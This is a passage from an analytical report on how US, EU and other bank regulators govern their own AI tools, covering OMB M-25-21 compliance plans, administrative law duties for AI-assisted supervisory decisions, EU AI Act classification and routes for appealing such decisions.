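M-25-21 required each agency to publish a compliance plan by the end of September 2025. The plans show that some agencies had built much more than others. *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Simon, 2025) describes a fairly complete process on paper, while the SEC's *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, 2025) describes one that the agency was still designing. The OCC is part of the Treasury, and *U.S. Department of the Treasury Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Malik, 2025) has each bureau assess its own tools.

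| Agency | Who decides on high-impact AI | How the agency checks it | How the agency would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | The chief AI officer must approve each use explicitly | Impact assessment, including a review of testing and validation plans | Technical controls can terminate non-compliant AI on the Board's systems |
| FDIC | The chief AI officer classifies the use, and executives decide whether to go ahead | Eight-item impact assessment, with independent internal review | Executives reconsider each use every year, and the security office helps shut down any they reject |
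| SEC | The chief AI officer plans to review each use and set criteria for it | The SEC plans to develop a process | The SEC plans to review how it retires systems |
| Treasury | Bureaus make a first assessment, and a departmental board can reclassify the use | Risk assessments, controlled testing and independent compliance reviews | Suspend access, halt operations, secure the data and fix the problem |

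The Federal Reserve Board has the strongest controls over what staff can do with AI. It monitors use, displays warnings about impermissible use and can discipline staff who break the rules. Penalties can deter people but not software, so it makes sense to combine them with a technical block. But monitoring works only if someone acts on the results, and the Board took no action in the 2022 data loss case described earlier.

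The Board's procedure for deciding which AI uses are high-impact may have a gap. Reviewers first consider whether a use is experimental or otherwise not in production, and only operational uses appear to go on to the remaining tests. If pilots count as experimental, this step would exempt all but six of the supervision division's 21 entries from those tests. The exemption is reasonable for a tool that nobody relies on yet, but harder to justify for a pilot that sorts banks into risk tiers.

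The reach of the Board's controls is also unclear. Its AI policy and its process for collecting information on AI uses both cover work it delegates to the regional Reserve Banks, yet its inventory lists no Reserve Bank tools. Perhaps Reserve Bank examiners use only the Board's tools, or perhaps the Board lists shared tools under its own divisions, but an outsider can't tell which.

The Board is also developing a framework that would let lower-level officials approve more uses. This could free its senior reviewers to focus on risky tools, as long as tools are initially classified correctly.

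The FDIC's assessment must cover eight items:

- the tool's intended purpose
- its expected benefit
- the quality of the data and the model's capability
- the potential impacts of using or not using it, including on privacy and civil rights
- the schedule and procedures for reassessment
- its costs
- the results of an independent review within the agency
- signed acceptance of the risk.

The items on the FDIC's list are nearly the same as those OMB requires in every agency's assessment. OMB has seven items because it combines purpose and benefit. The list is therefore evidence that the FDIC planned to comply, but it does not set a higher standard than OMB's.

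The independent review under M-25-21 could be useful, but the reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official can overrule them. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is responsible for the results of the work that the AI supports. For a tool that rates banks, that might be a senior manager in supervision. That manager would understand the damage a wrong rating can do, but might also be under pressure to finish examinations faster, and so have a reason to approve the tool.

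The FDIC had not decided how to handle appeals. Simon writes that the agency "will consider whether and how to develop remedies" for people affected by AI-enabled decisions.

The SEC had set up a governance group even though the memo did not require one, and its chief AI officer was drafting a risk framework for the whole agency. But the agency had not yet developed processes for waiving the minimum practices or confirming that staff followed them. Szczepanik also warns that the SEC may not have access to the code, models or model weights of the commercial systems it uses, because contractors typically own them. Without the weights, which are the numbers that determine a model's output, an agency can't inspect the model directly or keep a copy of the version it tested.

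OMB anticipated this problem. An agency without access can test a service by querying it and observing the answers, or it can give the supplier test data and get the results back. Querying is a good way to measure error rates and is enough for most of the tests described earlier, such as changing the loan figures in a copy of a file. Giving the supplier test data is less suitable for a financial regulator, because the most realistic data would be old examination files, which are confidential, and because a supplier that sees the test in advance could tune its model to pass.

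OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo on buying language models, may help a little. It directs agencies to get basic documentation from suppliers, such as a model card that describes how a model works and where it performs poorly. But a model card can't replace testing, because the supplier writes it and probably hasn't tried the model on bank examinations.

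The OCC's position is the hardest to establish. When GAO finished its audit in 2025, OCC officials were developing an AI risk framework and considering how to use the voluntary AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Treasury's plan does not name the OCC, so it is unclear whether the Treasury's board could reclassify an OCC tool as high-impact. That would be delicate, because the law bars the Treasury Secretary from intervening in individual matters before the Comptroller.

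At the time of GAO's audit, the other regulators' AI policies were also uneven. The Federal Reserve had recently introduced policies on designing, developing and deploying AI. The NCUA's policy banned the use of certain public AI tools on its devices. All seven regulators told GAO that their general technology policies, including those on data protection, security and model risk, also applied to AI.

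The plans are more than a year old, but the next ones are not due until autumn 2027 because M-25-21 requires an update only every two years. In October 2026 an SEC web page still directed readers to the agency's 2025 plan and inventory. The SEC may well have built the missing processes before the April 2026 deadline, but neither the plan nor the web page shows whether it did.

The inventories can also omit individual uses of AI, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use certain commercial AI products instead of listing every use. This probably explains why the Federal Reserve Board reports its chatbots only in broad ranges. Agencies must still list each high-impact use separately. If an examiner used a general chatbot to draft findings, the public might see a separate entry only if the agency had classified that use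 as high-impact.

### Other jurisdictions

The ECB has disclosed more about its tools than about the rules it applies to them. According to Vero's slides, staff make the final decisions, but the slides do not show who tests a tool, who can block it or what happens when it fails. No rule like M-25-21 requires the ECB to publish a general list of its AI uses with a risk label on each. But the ECB is subject to the EU's AI Act and the data protection rules for EU institutions, which give an outside body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, some authority over its AI.

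Canada's rules are stricter than those of the United States in some respects. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies across federal departments and agencies, including the bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. The directive covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, so a system need not be a principal basis for the decision to be covered. Agencies must score each system on a published questionnaire and place it in one of four impact levels. A human must make the final decision when a system is in the top two levels, and outside or otherwise qualified experts must review any system above the lowest level.

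The directive also addresses the access problem that the SEC described, by requiring the government to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems that departments buy. But it applies only to administrative decisions about a client, so it might not cover a tool used to choose which banks to examine. U.S. rules probably wouldn't cover such a tool either.

Most authorities have nothing as developed as this. In the Cambridge SupTech Lab's State of SupTech Report 2025, 37% of authorities had no formal framework for governing AI, and only 3% had a dedicated one. The rest presumably relied on general rules for data and technology, or had a framework in progress. The SEC would have been hard to classify in 2025 because it had a governance group but its framework was still in draft. The survey also can't show whether authorities with a framework follow it.

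### What the same agencies expect of banks

Since 2011, US banking agencies have expected banks to know which models they have, have each model tested by people who did not build it, and keep checking the results. GAO reports that the guidance in force during its audit described the independence, expertise and authority these validators should have, and gave examples of how to judge whether a model's design is sound. The guidance applied to models in general, with more rigour for the most important ones.

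This is an important difference from M-25-21, whose minimum practices do not apply below the high-impact threshold. For example, the Federal Reserve uses a risk model to help set the intensity of community bank examinations. If a bank used a similar model to decide which borrowers to review closely, examiners would expect independent validation. M-25-21 does not require this for the Federal Reserve's model, because the Board classifies it as not high-impact. The Board may well validate the model under its own model risk policy, but a bank cannot judge from the inventory entry how well it does so.

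The Federal Reserve has shown that a regulator can hold itself to the standard that applies to banks. A separate group within the Federal Reserve validates the models used in its annual stress tests of large banks, and outside academics have advised it on them. Those models directly affect how much capital a bank must hold, and banks have contested them for years, so the Federal Reserve has had a strong reason to test them thoroughly. Regulators have less outside pressure to test a search tool that banks have never heard of, because few banks are likely to object to it.

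The agencies can't simply adopt their current guidance for banks, however, because the April 2026 model risk guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. Banks must still run such tools safely under their general legal duties, but the guidance does not specify how to validate a chatbot that drafts text. M-25-21 covers generative AI, but its main controls apply only to AI labeled high-impact. A chatbot that drafts findings at a regulator could therefore face no detailed requirements under either document.

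M-25-21 calls for "suitable" human oversight but has no test of whether the oversight works, and none of the compliance plans includes a measure of how many errors the agency's reviewers catch. The OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners who review banks' AI partly fills this gap for banks. It is stricter than M-25-21 because it gives little credit to human approval if a person merely clicks to accept an output, which fits the evidence that reviewers often miss errors.

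| What the agencies expect of banks | Do they show that they meet it themselves? |
|---|---|
| A record of the models in use | Mostly. They publish inventories, but these may not list each use of commercial software. |
| Validation by people who did not build the model | Partly. M-25-21 requires an independent review of the impact assessment for high-impact AI. The Federal Reserve's plan mentions validation for tools that leave the pilot stage, but not who carries it out. |
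| Control over suppliers | Partly. The SEC may lack access to suppliers' models, though it can test their output. |
| Human approval that involves real checking | No. The plans promise human oversight but do not measure it. |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agencies because the public sees only a summary of what they do, whereas examiners see a bank's validation reports. An agency could meet all four expectations and still look poor in this table. But regulators do not accept summaries alone as assurance from banks, and they could publish more about their own testing without revealing anything about an individual firm.

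### Where a public body needs different rules

The FDIC's signed acceptance of risk identifies who is responsible for a tool, but the person who signs is accepting a risk to others. A bank that uses a poor credit model loses its own money first. It can decide how much risk to take, and an owner who dislikes the result can sell. If a regulator's tool is faulty, most of the harm falls on the firms it misjudges or on the deposit insurance fund. A bank can't easily move to another regulator, so a way to appeal matters more to it than the signature.

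Public bodies must also keep records. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that under recent National Archives guidance, federal staff who use AI for "personal convenience" need not follow record-keeping rules. That is sensible when an examiner has a chatbot tidy up a to-do list, but it is a problem if the examiner has it summarise a bank's loan files and then writes a finding from the summary. If the summary left out something important, a record of it may be the only evidence of why the finding is wrong. An agency would need to decide which prompts count as personal convenience before its examiners start deleting them.

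GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes two principles that OMB's December 2025 memo applies to the AI that agencies buy: it must give accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and it must not favour an ideology. Political neutrality matters more for a regulator than for a bank, and it is a reasonable demand in bank supervision, where the OCC and FDIC have just banned examiners from pressing banks to drop customers over their political views. But a politically neutral tool can still misjudge a loan book. Acknowledging uncertainty would help examiners more, provided someone checks whether the tool expresses uncertainty in the cases it gets wrong.

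M-25-21 also requires agencies to share custom AI code with other agencies and, where practicable, release it to the public, unless this would put their work at risk. Banks are not expected to do this. Regulators could share a document search tool fairly safely, but not the details of a model that flags suspicious trades. The exception is broad enough to cover such a model, but an agency could also use it to withhold a weak model that would embarrass it.

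Agencies also have no equivalent of a bank examiner. A bank that ignores guidance on model risk can expect criticism at its next examination, while an agency that ignores OMB's memorandum M-25-21 answers mainly to OMB and to its own chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI. The Department of Homeland Security's directive prohibits relying solely on AI for civil penalties, among other things, but since September 2026 the department's chief AI officer has been able to waive even these prohibitions, within the limits of law and government-wide policy.

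GAO could test regulators' AI tools as an outsider, but its 2025 audit examined the agencies' guidance for banks more rigorously than their own use of AI. It compared the banking agencies' model risk guidance with the NIST framework, practice by practice, and recommended that the NCUA write more detailed guidance for credit unions. For the regulators' own AI, GAO reviewed policies and inventories, interviewed officials and made no recommendations.

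## What does the law require of a supervisory decision prepared with AI?

Banks can't enforce M-25-21, but they can ask a court to set aside an unlawful order. In both the United States and the EU, an authorised official must make the decision, give reasons for it, hear the firm and rely on relevant evidence. Legislatures and courts developed these duties with human officials in mind. The duties still apply when an agency uses AI, but it is less clear how an official can meet them.

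### Who has the authority to decide

US statutes specify who may exercise a regulator's powers. The Federal Reserve Board can delegate many of its functions to its members, its employees, administrative law judges and the Reserve Banks. The Comptroller of the Currency can delegate to an authorised employee, representative or agent. In law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts for someone else, so the word probably doesn't allow the Comptroller to delegate a decision to an AI agent.

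In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that US constitutional law leaves plenty of room for machine learning. Congress may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and an algorithm needs an even more precise instruction, because someone has to state mathematically what it should predict or maximise. Courts are wary of delegation to private parties because those parties may pursue their own interests, but an algorithm has no interests of its own. If officials treat its output as one consideration among several, the algorithm is more like a measuring instrument than a decision-maker.

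The argument works well for a model that predicts bank failures, but less well for a general language model, whose objective comes from the supplier and has little to do with banking. A constitutional argument also doesn't settle what a particular statute permits.

In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that agencies may presumptively delegate decisions to their own staff, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorised it. Outsiders may supply facts and advice, as long as the agency doesn't accept these without its own review. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to a commercial AI model.

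The official who makes a decision must also consider the evidence for it. The Supreme Court held this in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), after livestock market agencies complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without doing so. The Court allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence first, and an AI summary could probably do some of that sifting. But in 1941, in a later round of the same dispute, the Court discouraged judges from questioning officials about how they had reached a decision. A bank that suspects an official of signing an AI draft without reading it will therefore find it hard to prove.

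The answer is different in Australia. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer used a template system to generate a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement of a debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The taxpayer lost as a result, so requiring human thought doesn't always protect the person affected.

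EU law on delegation is more specific. *Decision (EU) 2017/933 of the European Central Bank* (2017) allows the Governing Council to delegate clearly defined supervisory powers to heads of work units, who are senior managers. The managers sign the resulting decisions, but the Governing Council remains responsible for them. The Supervisory Board's secretariat keeps a record of each one.

A European Central Bank decision, for example, lets managers approve bank mergers that have a limited effect on capital, liquidity and governance, according to RegAlert's *Decision (EU) 2026/564 of the European Central Bank on delegation of powers* (2026). Refusals and complex or sensitive cases stay with the Supervisory Board and Governing Council. An AI tool could help prepare the routine approvals, which few banks would challenge in court. But nothing in the delegation framework allows a manager to pass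 the power to software.

### When a score becomes the decision

In a consumer credit case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered when a recommendation amounts to a decision. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit information agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but refused to say how it weighted each factor. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

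Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the credit agency involved, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score is such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say that it had not decided anything and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

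EU law prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract requires the decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The safeguards must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision.

This rule protects only individuals, so a bank can't use it to contest a capital requirement, however heavily the ECB relied on a model. But supervisors also make decisions about people, most obviously when they assess whether someone is fit to be a bank director. The ECB's Heimdall tool supports these assessments, according to *ECB*, the consultancy iason's summary of a speech by the ECB's Pedro Machado. National authorities must follow the GDPR, while the ECB must follow a separate regulation for EU institutions that contains an almost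 identical rule.

Whether the SCHUFA ruling would apply to such a tool depends largely on how officials use it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led lenders to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The equivalent measure for a fitness tool is how often a negative result leads to a rejection.

Suppose a tool flags 50 of 1,000 candidates as unsuitable, and the supervisor accepts the other 950. If the supervisor rejects 48 of the 50, the flag looks very much like a decision. If it rejects only 10, the flag is closer to advice. The overall rate of agreement hides this difference, because even in the second case the supervisor agrees with the tool on 960 candidates, or 96%.

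A supervisor could reply that it investigated each of the 48 separately before rejecting them, and that it controls both the tool and the decision, so it can explain the result in a way that OQ's lender could not. A court could reasonably distinguish the SCHUFA case on these grounds. But an official's signature alone would probably not be enough, since a separate organisation made the final decision in that case and the Court still treated the score as a decision. If the prohibition did apply, the ECB would need a legal basis for automated decisions, and the 2013 SSM Regulation doesn't expressly provide one.

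### Reasons

US courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court interpreted this to mean that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain a rational connection between the facts and its choice.

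Courts also judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The SEC had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising, citing fairness principles from earlier court rulings. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the refusal, and would not uphold it on other grounds. The SEC reconsidered, reached the same result for reasons based on its own experience, and won in 1947.

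If an OCC order relied on faulty reasoning from an AI draft, the agency's lawyers couldn't defend the order in court with a better analysis. The OCC would have to reconsider the order, although it might well reissue it with new reasons.

Reasons can also be invalid because they are not the real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had decided to add it before they looked for a reason. As discussed earlier, a language model's stated reasons may leave out what produced its answer. This probably doesn't make an order unlawful if an official checked the reasons and adopted them as their own. If the official only signed the order, the stated reasons are nobody's real reasons, but the bank would rarely be able to show this.

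US courts have long accepted decisions based on computer models. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a federal appeals court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to rely on such a model, but expected the agency to disclose the model's data and assumptions and to admit uncertainty. The agency also had to remain responsible for the decision. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) suggests that machine learning could readily meet administrative law's principles and might serve some of them better than officials do now. But *Sierra Club* involved a conventional model that experts could inspect, and the SEC has said that it may lack access to its suppliers' models.

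EU institutions must give reasons for their decisions under both the EU's founding treaties and the right to good administration in the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The SSM Regulation repeats this duty for ECB decisions. The reasons don't have to cover every fact, but they must be detailed enough for the bank to tell whether it has grounds for a challenge and for a court to review the decision.

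In *Challenges for AI-Enhanced Banking Supervision*, Azzutti and Batista summarise an argument from their working paper with Wolf-Georg Ringe. The duty to give reasons, they say, lets people understand, contest and review ECB decisions. If officials can't understand how a machine-learning model reached its output, they can't explain a decision based on it, so the bank can't contest the decision and a court can't review it. They conclude that opaque models could make AI-assisted decisions unlawful, and recommend banning tools that their users can't meaningfully control or understand.

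The CJEU's ruling in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) gives this argument some support. The case concerned an EU law under which authorities screen airline passenger data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court held that the law did not allow self-learning AI that changes its own criteria without human involvement. It added that an opaque program might make it impossible to understand why a passenger had been selected, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy.

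The ECB has to state the reasons for its decision, but it doesn't have to explain how its staff first came to suspect a problem. Suppose an opaque model flags a bank's property lending. Examiners then read 60 loan files and find that 20 contain out-of-date valuations, and the ECB orders the bank to correct them. The bank can contest each of the 20 findings without knowing anything about the model, and a court can review the same files. A supervisor may act on an anonymous tip in much the same way, as long as it checks the facts.

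This reply doesn't work if the model's output is one of the reasons for the decision, as when the ECB requires more capital because a model predicts heavy losses. Examiners can't confirm a future loss by reading loan files. They would have to explain what the prediction assumes and how accurate similar predictions have been, or justify the extra capital without the prediction.

The reply also depends on how well the official checked, and the experiments described earlier suggest that reviewers miss many errors. An official might confirm that all 20 valuations are out of date but overlook a government guarantee that covers most of the loans. Azzutti and Batista are therefore right about decisions that depend on an unexplained output, but their argument is too broad if it covers every decision prepared with an opaque model.

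### A hearing and access to the file

Under Article 22 of the SSM Regulation, the ECB must hear the people or firms concerned before it adopts a supervisory decision. It may base the decision only on objections they have been able to comment on. They can also see the ECB's file, except for confidential information and other parties' business secrets.

A bank normally has two weeks to comment in writing, and sometimes only three working days. The ECB can treat its internal documents as confidential, so it could probably withhold an AI tool's first draft or its list of flagged banks. But if the ECB relies on a model's output as an objection, the bank must be able to comment on that output, so the ECB would have to disclose enough for the bank to respond usefully or leave the output out of its case.

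The ECB can adopt a provisional decision before hearing the bank if it needs to act urgently to prevent significant damage to the financial system, but it must then hear the bank as soon as possible. An AI warning of a likely bank run might help to show urgency, but a warning from a model that often gives false alarms would be poor evidence. The ECB can't postpone the hearing when it imposes a fine, which can reach 10% of annual turnover or twice the profit from the breach.

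A faulty hearing doesn't always make the decision invalid. EU courts have upheld decisions that used undisclosed information when the outcome would not have been substantially different without it. An undisclosed AI output might therefore not invalidate a decision if it merely repeated what the disclosed loan files showed.

In the United States, the OCC must serve a bank with a notice of charges before it can issue a final cease-and-desist order over the bank's objection. The bank can then demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, where it can see the evidence and question witnesses. The bank can't cross-examine a model, so the OCC would need a witness who can explain the model's output.

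In *Ohio Bell Telephone v. Public Utilities Commission* (1937), a state regulator had valued a telephone company's property partly from price trends that it never put on the record. The Supreme Court held that this was unfair because the company had no opportunity to challenge the figures. A regulator that relied on an AI model's undisclosed comparison with other banks could face the same objection. It couldn't hand over the other banks' files, which are secret, but it might be able to disclose anonymised figures.

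A case closer to modern AI involved Houston's school district, which had used a private company's secret algorithm to score teachers' performance. In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. This was one judge's pre-trial ruling, and the parties later settled, so it is weak authority for a bank. But a bank would face the same problem if a regulator used a supplier's secret model to rate it.

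In the United States, the requirements of due process depend partly on how much an extra procedure would reduce the risk of error. Coglianese and Lehr argue that accurate algorithms can do well under this test, which is reasonable if an agency has measured their accuracy. But a model with a low average error rate can still be wrong about a particular bank's loans, and a hearing is meant to find out whether it is.

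AI can also undermine a hearing after the bank has responded. Suppose the bank sends an 80-page reply and the official reads only an AI summary that leaves out the bank's best argument. The bank has had an opportunity to comment, but the official hasn't considered that argument. Under *Morgan*, staff may analyse evidence for the person who decides. The same reasoning might allow an AI summary, but it would be much safer for the official to read the reply.

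### Equal treatment and relevant evidence

Regulators should treat comparable firms alike, and a shared model may help with that. But EU law also forbids treating different situations alike without an objective justification, and AI may make that mistake more likely.

In *BNP Paribas v ECB* and related cases (2020), the EU's General Court annulled a requirement that the ECB had imposed on several French banks, because the ECB had not properly examined each bank's situation. The banks had promised to make future payments to funds that help to deal with failing banks, and the ECB had required them to deduct these commitments from their capital. The cases did not involve AI, but a tool that suggests the same measure for every bank with a similar profile could lead the ECB to repeat the error.

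EU courts check that the ECB's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion, but they do not redo complex assessments. In *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (2023), the CJEU overturned a ruling in a bank's favour because the lower court had substituted its own view of the risks for the ECB's. This deference makes the ECB's own testing more important, because a court might not question an AI-assisted judgement that looks plausible and rests on accurate facts.

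In formal US proceedings, an agency must base its order on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence." A risk score would probably not meet that standard without evidence of how well the model works. SEC cases often go to ordinary courts, which have their own rules of evidence. In August 2025, a committee of the federal judiciary proposed requiring machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony.

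Agencies must also leave out factors that the law excludes, but a tool trained on old findings might flag a bank for one of them, such as reputation risk. If examiners then find a credit problem, their order may be lawful even though the tool flagged the bank for a forbidden reason. The order would be harder to defend if the tool also influenced its severity. A bank could hardly detect this influence from outside, so the agency would have to test for it.

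For individuals, equal treatment includes protection from discrimination. The US Constitution generally forbids only intentional discrimination by the government. So an SEC model that flagged traders from one ethnic group more often would probably not violate the Constitution unless someone intended that result. EU data protection law is more demanding. According to a passage of the GDPR that the CJEU relied on in the SCHUFA case, organisations that profile people should prevent discriminatory effects, even unintended ones.

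### How the EU AI Act classifies a supervisor's tools

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. At least in principle, the ECB must apply the Act to its own supervision, a question raised in University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2024). Recital 23, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says the Act should apply to EU institutions when they provide or use AI systems. The Act also covers national supervisors that use AI.

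But most of their tools are probably not high-risk. Apart from certain products and safety components, a system is high-risk only if its use is listed in Annex III. Prudential supervision, which concerns the financial soundness of banks and insurers, is not listed. A tool that proposes a bank's rating or drafts a finding about its lending would therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties, however much it affected the bank. M-25-21 is broader in this respect because its general definition can cover uses that OMB did not list.

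Some entries in Annex III come close to covering supervisors' tools. One covers tools that assess the creditworthiness of people, but not of banks. Another, in the text reproduced by Springlex (2024), covers help with interpreting facts and law and with "applying the law to a concrete set of facts". That describes drafting a supervisory finding well, but the entry concerns judicial authorities and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A securities regulator with powers to investigate crimes such as insider dealing might come under the entries on law enforcement.

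Tools for assessing bank directors are the hardest to classify. The Act lists AI used in recruitment or selection, including to evaluate candidates, as high-risk. A supervisor doesn't recruit a bank's directors, but it can prevent them from taking or keeping the job, so a court could decide either way on whether the entry covers these tools. If such a tool were high-risk, a rejected candidate might have a right to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

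Recital 58, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that AI systems provided for by EU law should not count as high-risk if they detect fraud in financial services or calculate the capital requirements of banks and insurers. This might cover some supervisory tools, but a system that the ECB simply chose to build is not necessarily "provided for" by EU law. The question matters little in practice, since a tool that assesses only banks is not on the high-risk list anyway.

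The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain with practical examples how the Commission interprets the high-risk rules. The guidelines can't add to Annex III, and the CJEU has the final say on what the Act means. Under an amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III will not apply until 2 December 2027.

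A tool can be unlawful even if it falls outside the high-risk category. The ECB would still have to give reasons, hear the bank and examine its situation, because those duties come from other laws.

### Formal decisions and informal pressure

Most of these duties apply to formal decisions, but supervisors do much of their work through findings, letters and meetings.

| Duty | US formal order | US finding or rating | Binding ECB decision | ECB letter or recommendation |
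|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Required, with evidence on the record | OCC and FDIC findings must meet the new legal test. Ratings follow published criteria. | Required by the SSM Regulation | No equivalent duty |
| Hearing | Before an administrative law judge, if the bank contests the charges | No formal hearing, though the bank can respond to examiners | Required, usually before the decision | Not required |
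| Access to the file | The bank can see the evidence against it | No general right to examiners' working papers | Yes, apart from confidential information | No equivalent right |

The OCC would have to prove its case to get a cease-and-desist order against the bank with weak commercial property lending, but examiners can issue a matter requiring attention without giving the bank a hearing. The OCC and FDIC's new test requires findings to be linked to material harm or a breach of law. This limits what an AI tool may draft, but the test doesn't require the agency to tell the bank that a tool drafted a finding.

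The ECB has tried to limit informal pressure in another way. It publishes guides that describe good practice, and banks often treat them as rules. Its current position, according to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026), is that departing from a guide should not by itself trigger a supervisory response. Supervisory teams should identify the underlying risk, consider the bank's circumstances and explain how their conclusions relate to the law. An AI tool could easily list every way a bank's policies differ from a guide, but sending the bank that list as criticism would contradict the ECB's approach, even if every item were correct.

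Informal findings can later become evidence in a formal case. If the OCC seeks an order because a bank ignored findings, it may have to defend those findings too. By then the examiner may have left and the supplier may have replaced the AI model, so the agency needs to record its reasons for each finding from the start.

It is unclear whether any court has ruled on a financial supervisor's use of AI. The rulings above on scoring and screening systems concern borrowers, air passengers and teachers. Cases about supervision may be slow to appear, because many banks would rather fix the problems a supervisor finds than challenge its findings, and a bank can't object to an AI tool if it doesn't know the supervisor used one.

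## Who outside the agency can review such a decision, and what evidence do they need?

A US bank that disputes a rating usually appeals to other officials of the same agency, not to a judge. A 1994 law, 12 U.S.C. § 4806, requires each banking agency to have an "independent intra-agency appellate process". Under the law, reviewers are independent if they don't report, directly or indirectly, to the official who made the decision. A reviewer can therefore work for the agency that chose the AI tool and use the same tool.

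In the United States and at the ECB, only some of the main routes for reviewing a decision lead to a reviewer outside the agency, and several of those reviewers can't change an individual decision.

| Route | Outside the agency? | Who can start it | What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency appeal | No | The bank | Mainly what the bank and agency staff submit | A different rating or finding |
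| US agency ombudsman | No | Anyone who has a problem with the agency's regulation | Varies by agency | Usually nothing, though the OCC's Ombudsman has decided appeals |
| US courts | Yes | A bank or person harmed by a final decision | The agency's record, and sometimes more | Can set the decision aside |
| US inspectors general | Partly. They are independent by law but belong to the agency or its parent department. | The inspector general, sometimes after a complaint | Nearly all agency records | Nothing. They recommend changes. |
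| GAO | Yes | Congress or GAO itself | Most agency records, including examination files | Nothing. It recommends changes. |
| ECB Administrative Board of Review | No, though current ECB staff can't be members | The bank or person concerned, within one month | The ECB's file | Nothing. It gives an opinion, and the ECB must then decide again. |
| EU courts | Yes | The bank or person concerned, normally within two months | Both sides' evidence, and documents they order the ECB to produce | Can annul the decision |
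| European Court of Auditors | Yes | The auditors themselves | Documents they need to audit the ECB's efficiency | Nothing. They recommend changes. |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Yes | An individual who complains, or the Supervisor | Personal data and other information needed for an investigation | Corrections, a ban on using the data, or fines |

### Appeals inside US agencies

The FDIC has repeatedly changed who hears appeals. From 1995, a committee of board members and senior officials made the final decision. The agency created a separate appeals office in 2021, abolished it in 2022 before it had heard a case, and opened a new one on 4 August 2026, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *FDIC announces Office of Supervisory Appeals is operational* (2026). The FDIC's launch announcement names three reviewing officials. All three used to work for the FDIC, and two have also held senior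 jobs at banks, but the announcement doesn't mention any experience testing AI models.

The FDIC's *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*, which its board approved in January 2026, set out the procedure. A bank first asks the director of the division that made the decision to reconsider it. The bank can then appeal to a three-member panel, which reviews the decision more closely than most courts would and reaches its own conclusion without deferring to either side.

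A bank that appeals has the burden of proof but no right to demand documents. The FDIC must share with the bank whatever its staff submit to the panel, but the guidelines don't require staff to submit an AI tool's log, so a bank could complete its appeal without learning that a tool drafted the finding.

The panel also can't overturn a decision if the result would conflict with FDIC policy, and the agency's lawyers can make it revise a ruling for that reason. Suppose FDIC policy required examiners to use a particular model, and a bank argued that the model was unfit for the job. The lawyers might treat this as a challenge to the policy and refer it to the chair's office. The bank would do better to argue that the model misread its loan files.

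If everyone uses the full time allowed, the final ruling comes 270 days after the bank receives its examination report (60 + 45 + 30 + 90 + 45). The supplier may have replaced the model by then. A fault found in the meantime can still count, because the panel considers facts that existed at the time of the decision "even if later discovered". But the panel would have to approve any evidence of the fault that the bank hadn't shown the division director.

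In February 2026, the OCC proposed that a board made up of the chief national bank examiner and two "term appointees" decide banks' appeals instead of the Ombudsman, who would become a neutral liaison (Orrick InfoBytes, *OCC proposes revisions to process for banks to appeal material supervisory determinations*, 2026). If the chief national bank examiner had approved an AI tool for use in examinations, that official would have a conflict of interest in judging its mistakes.

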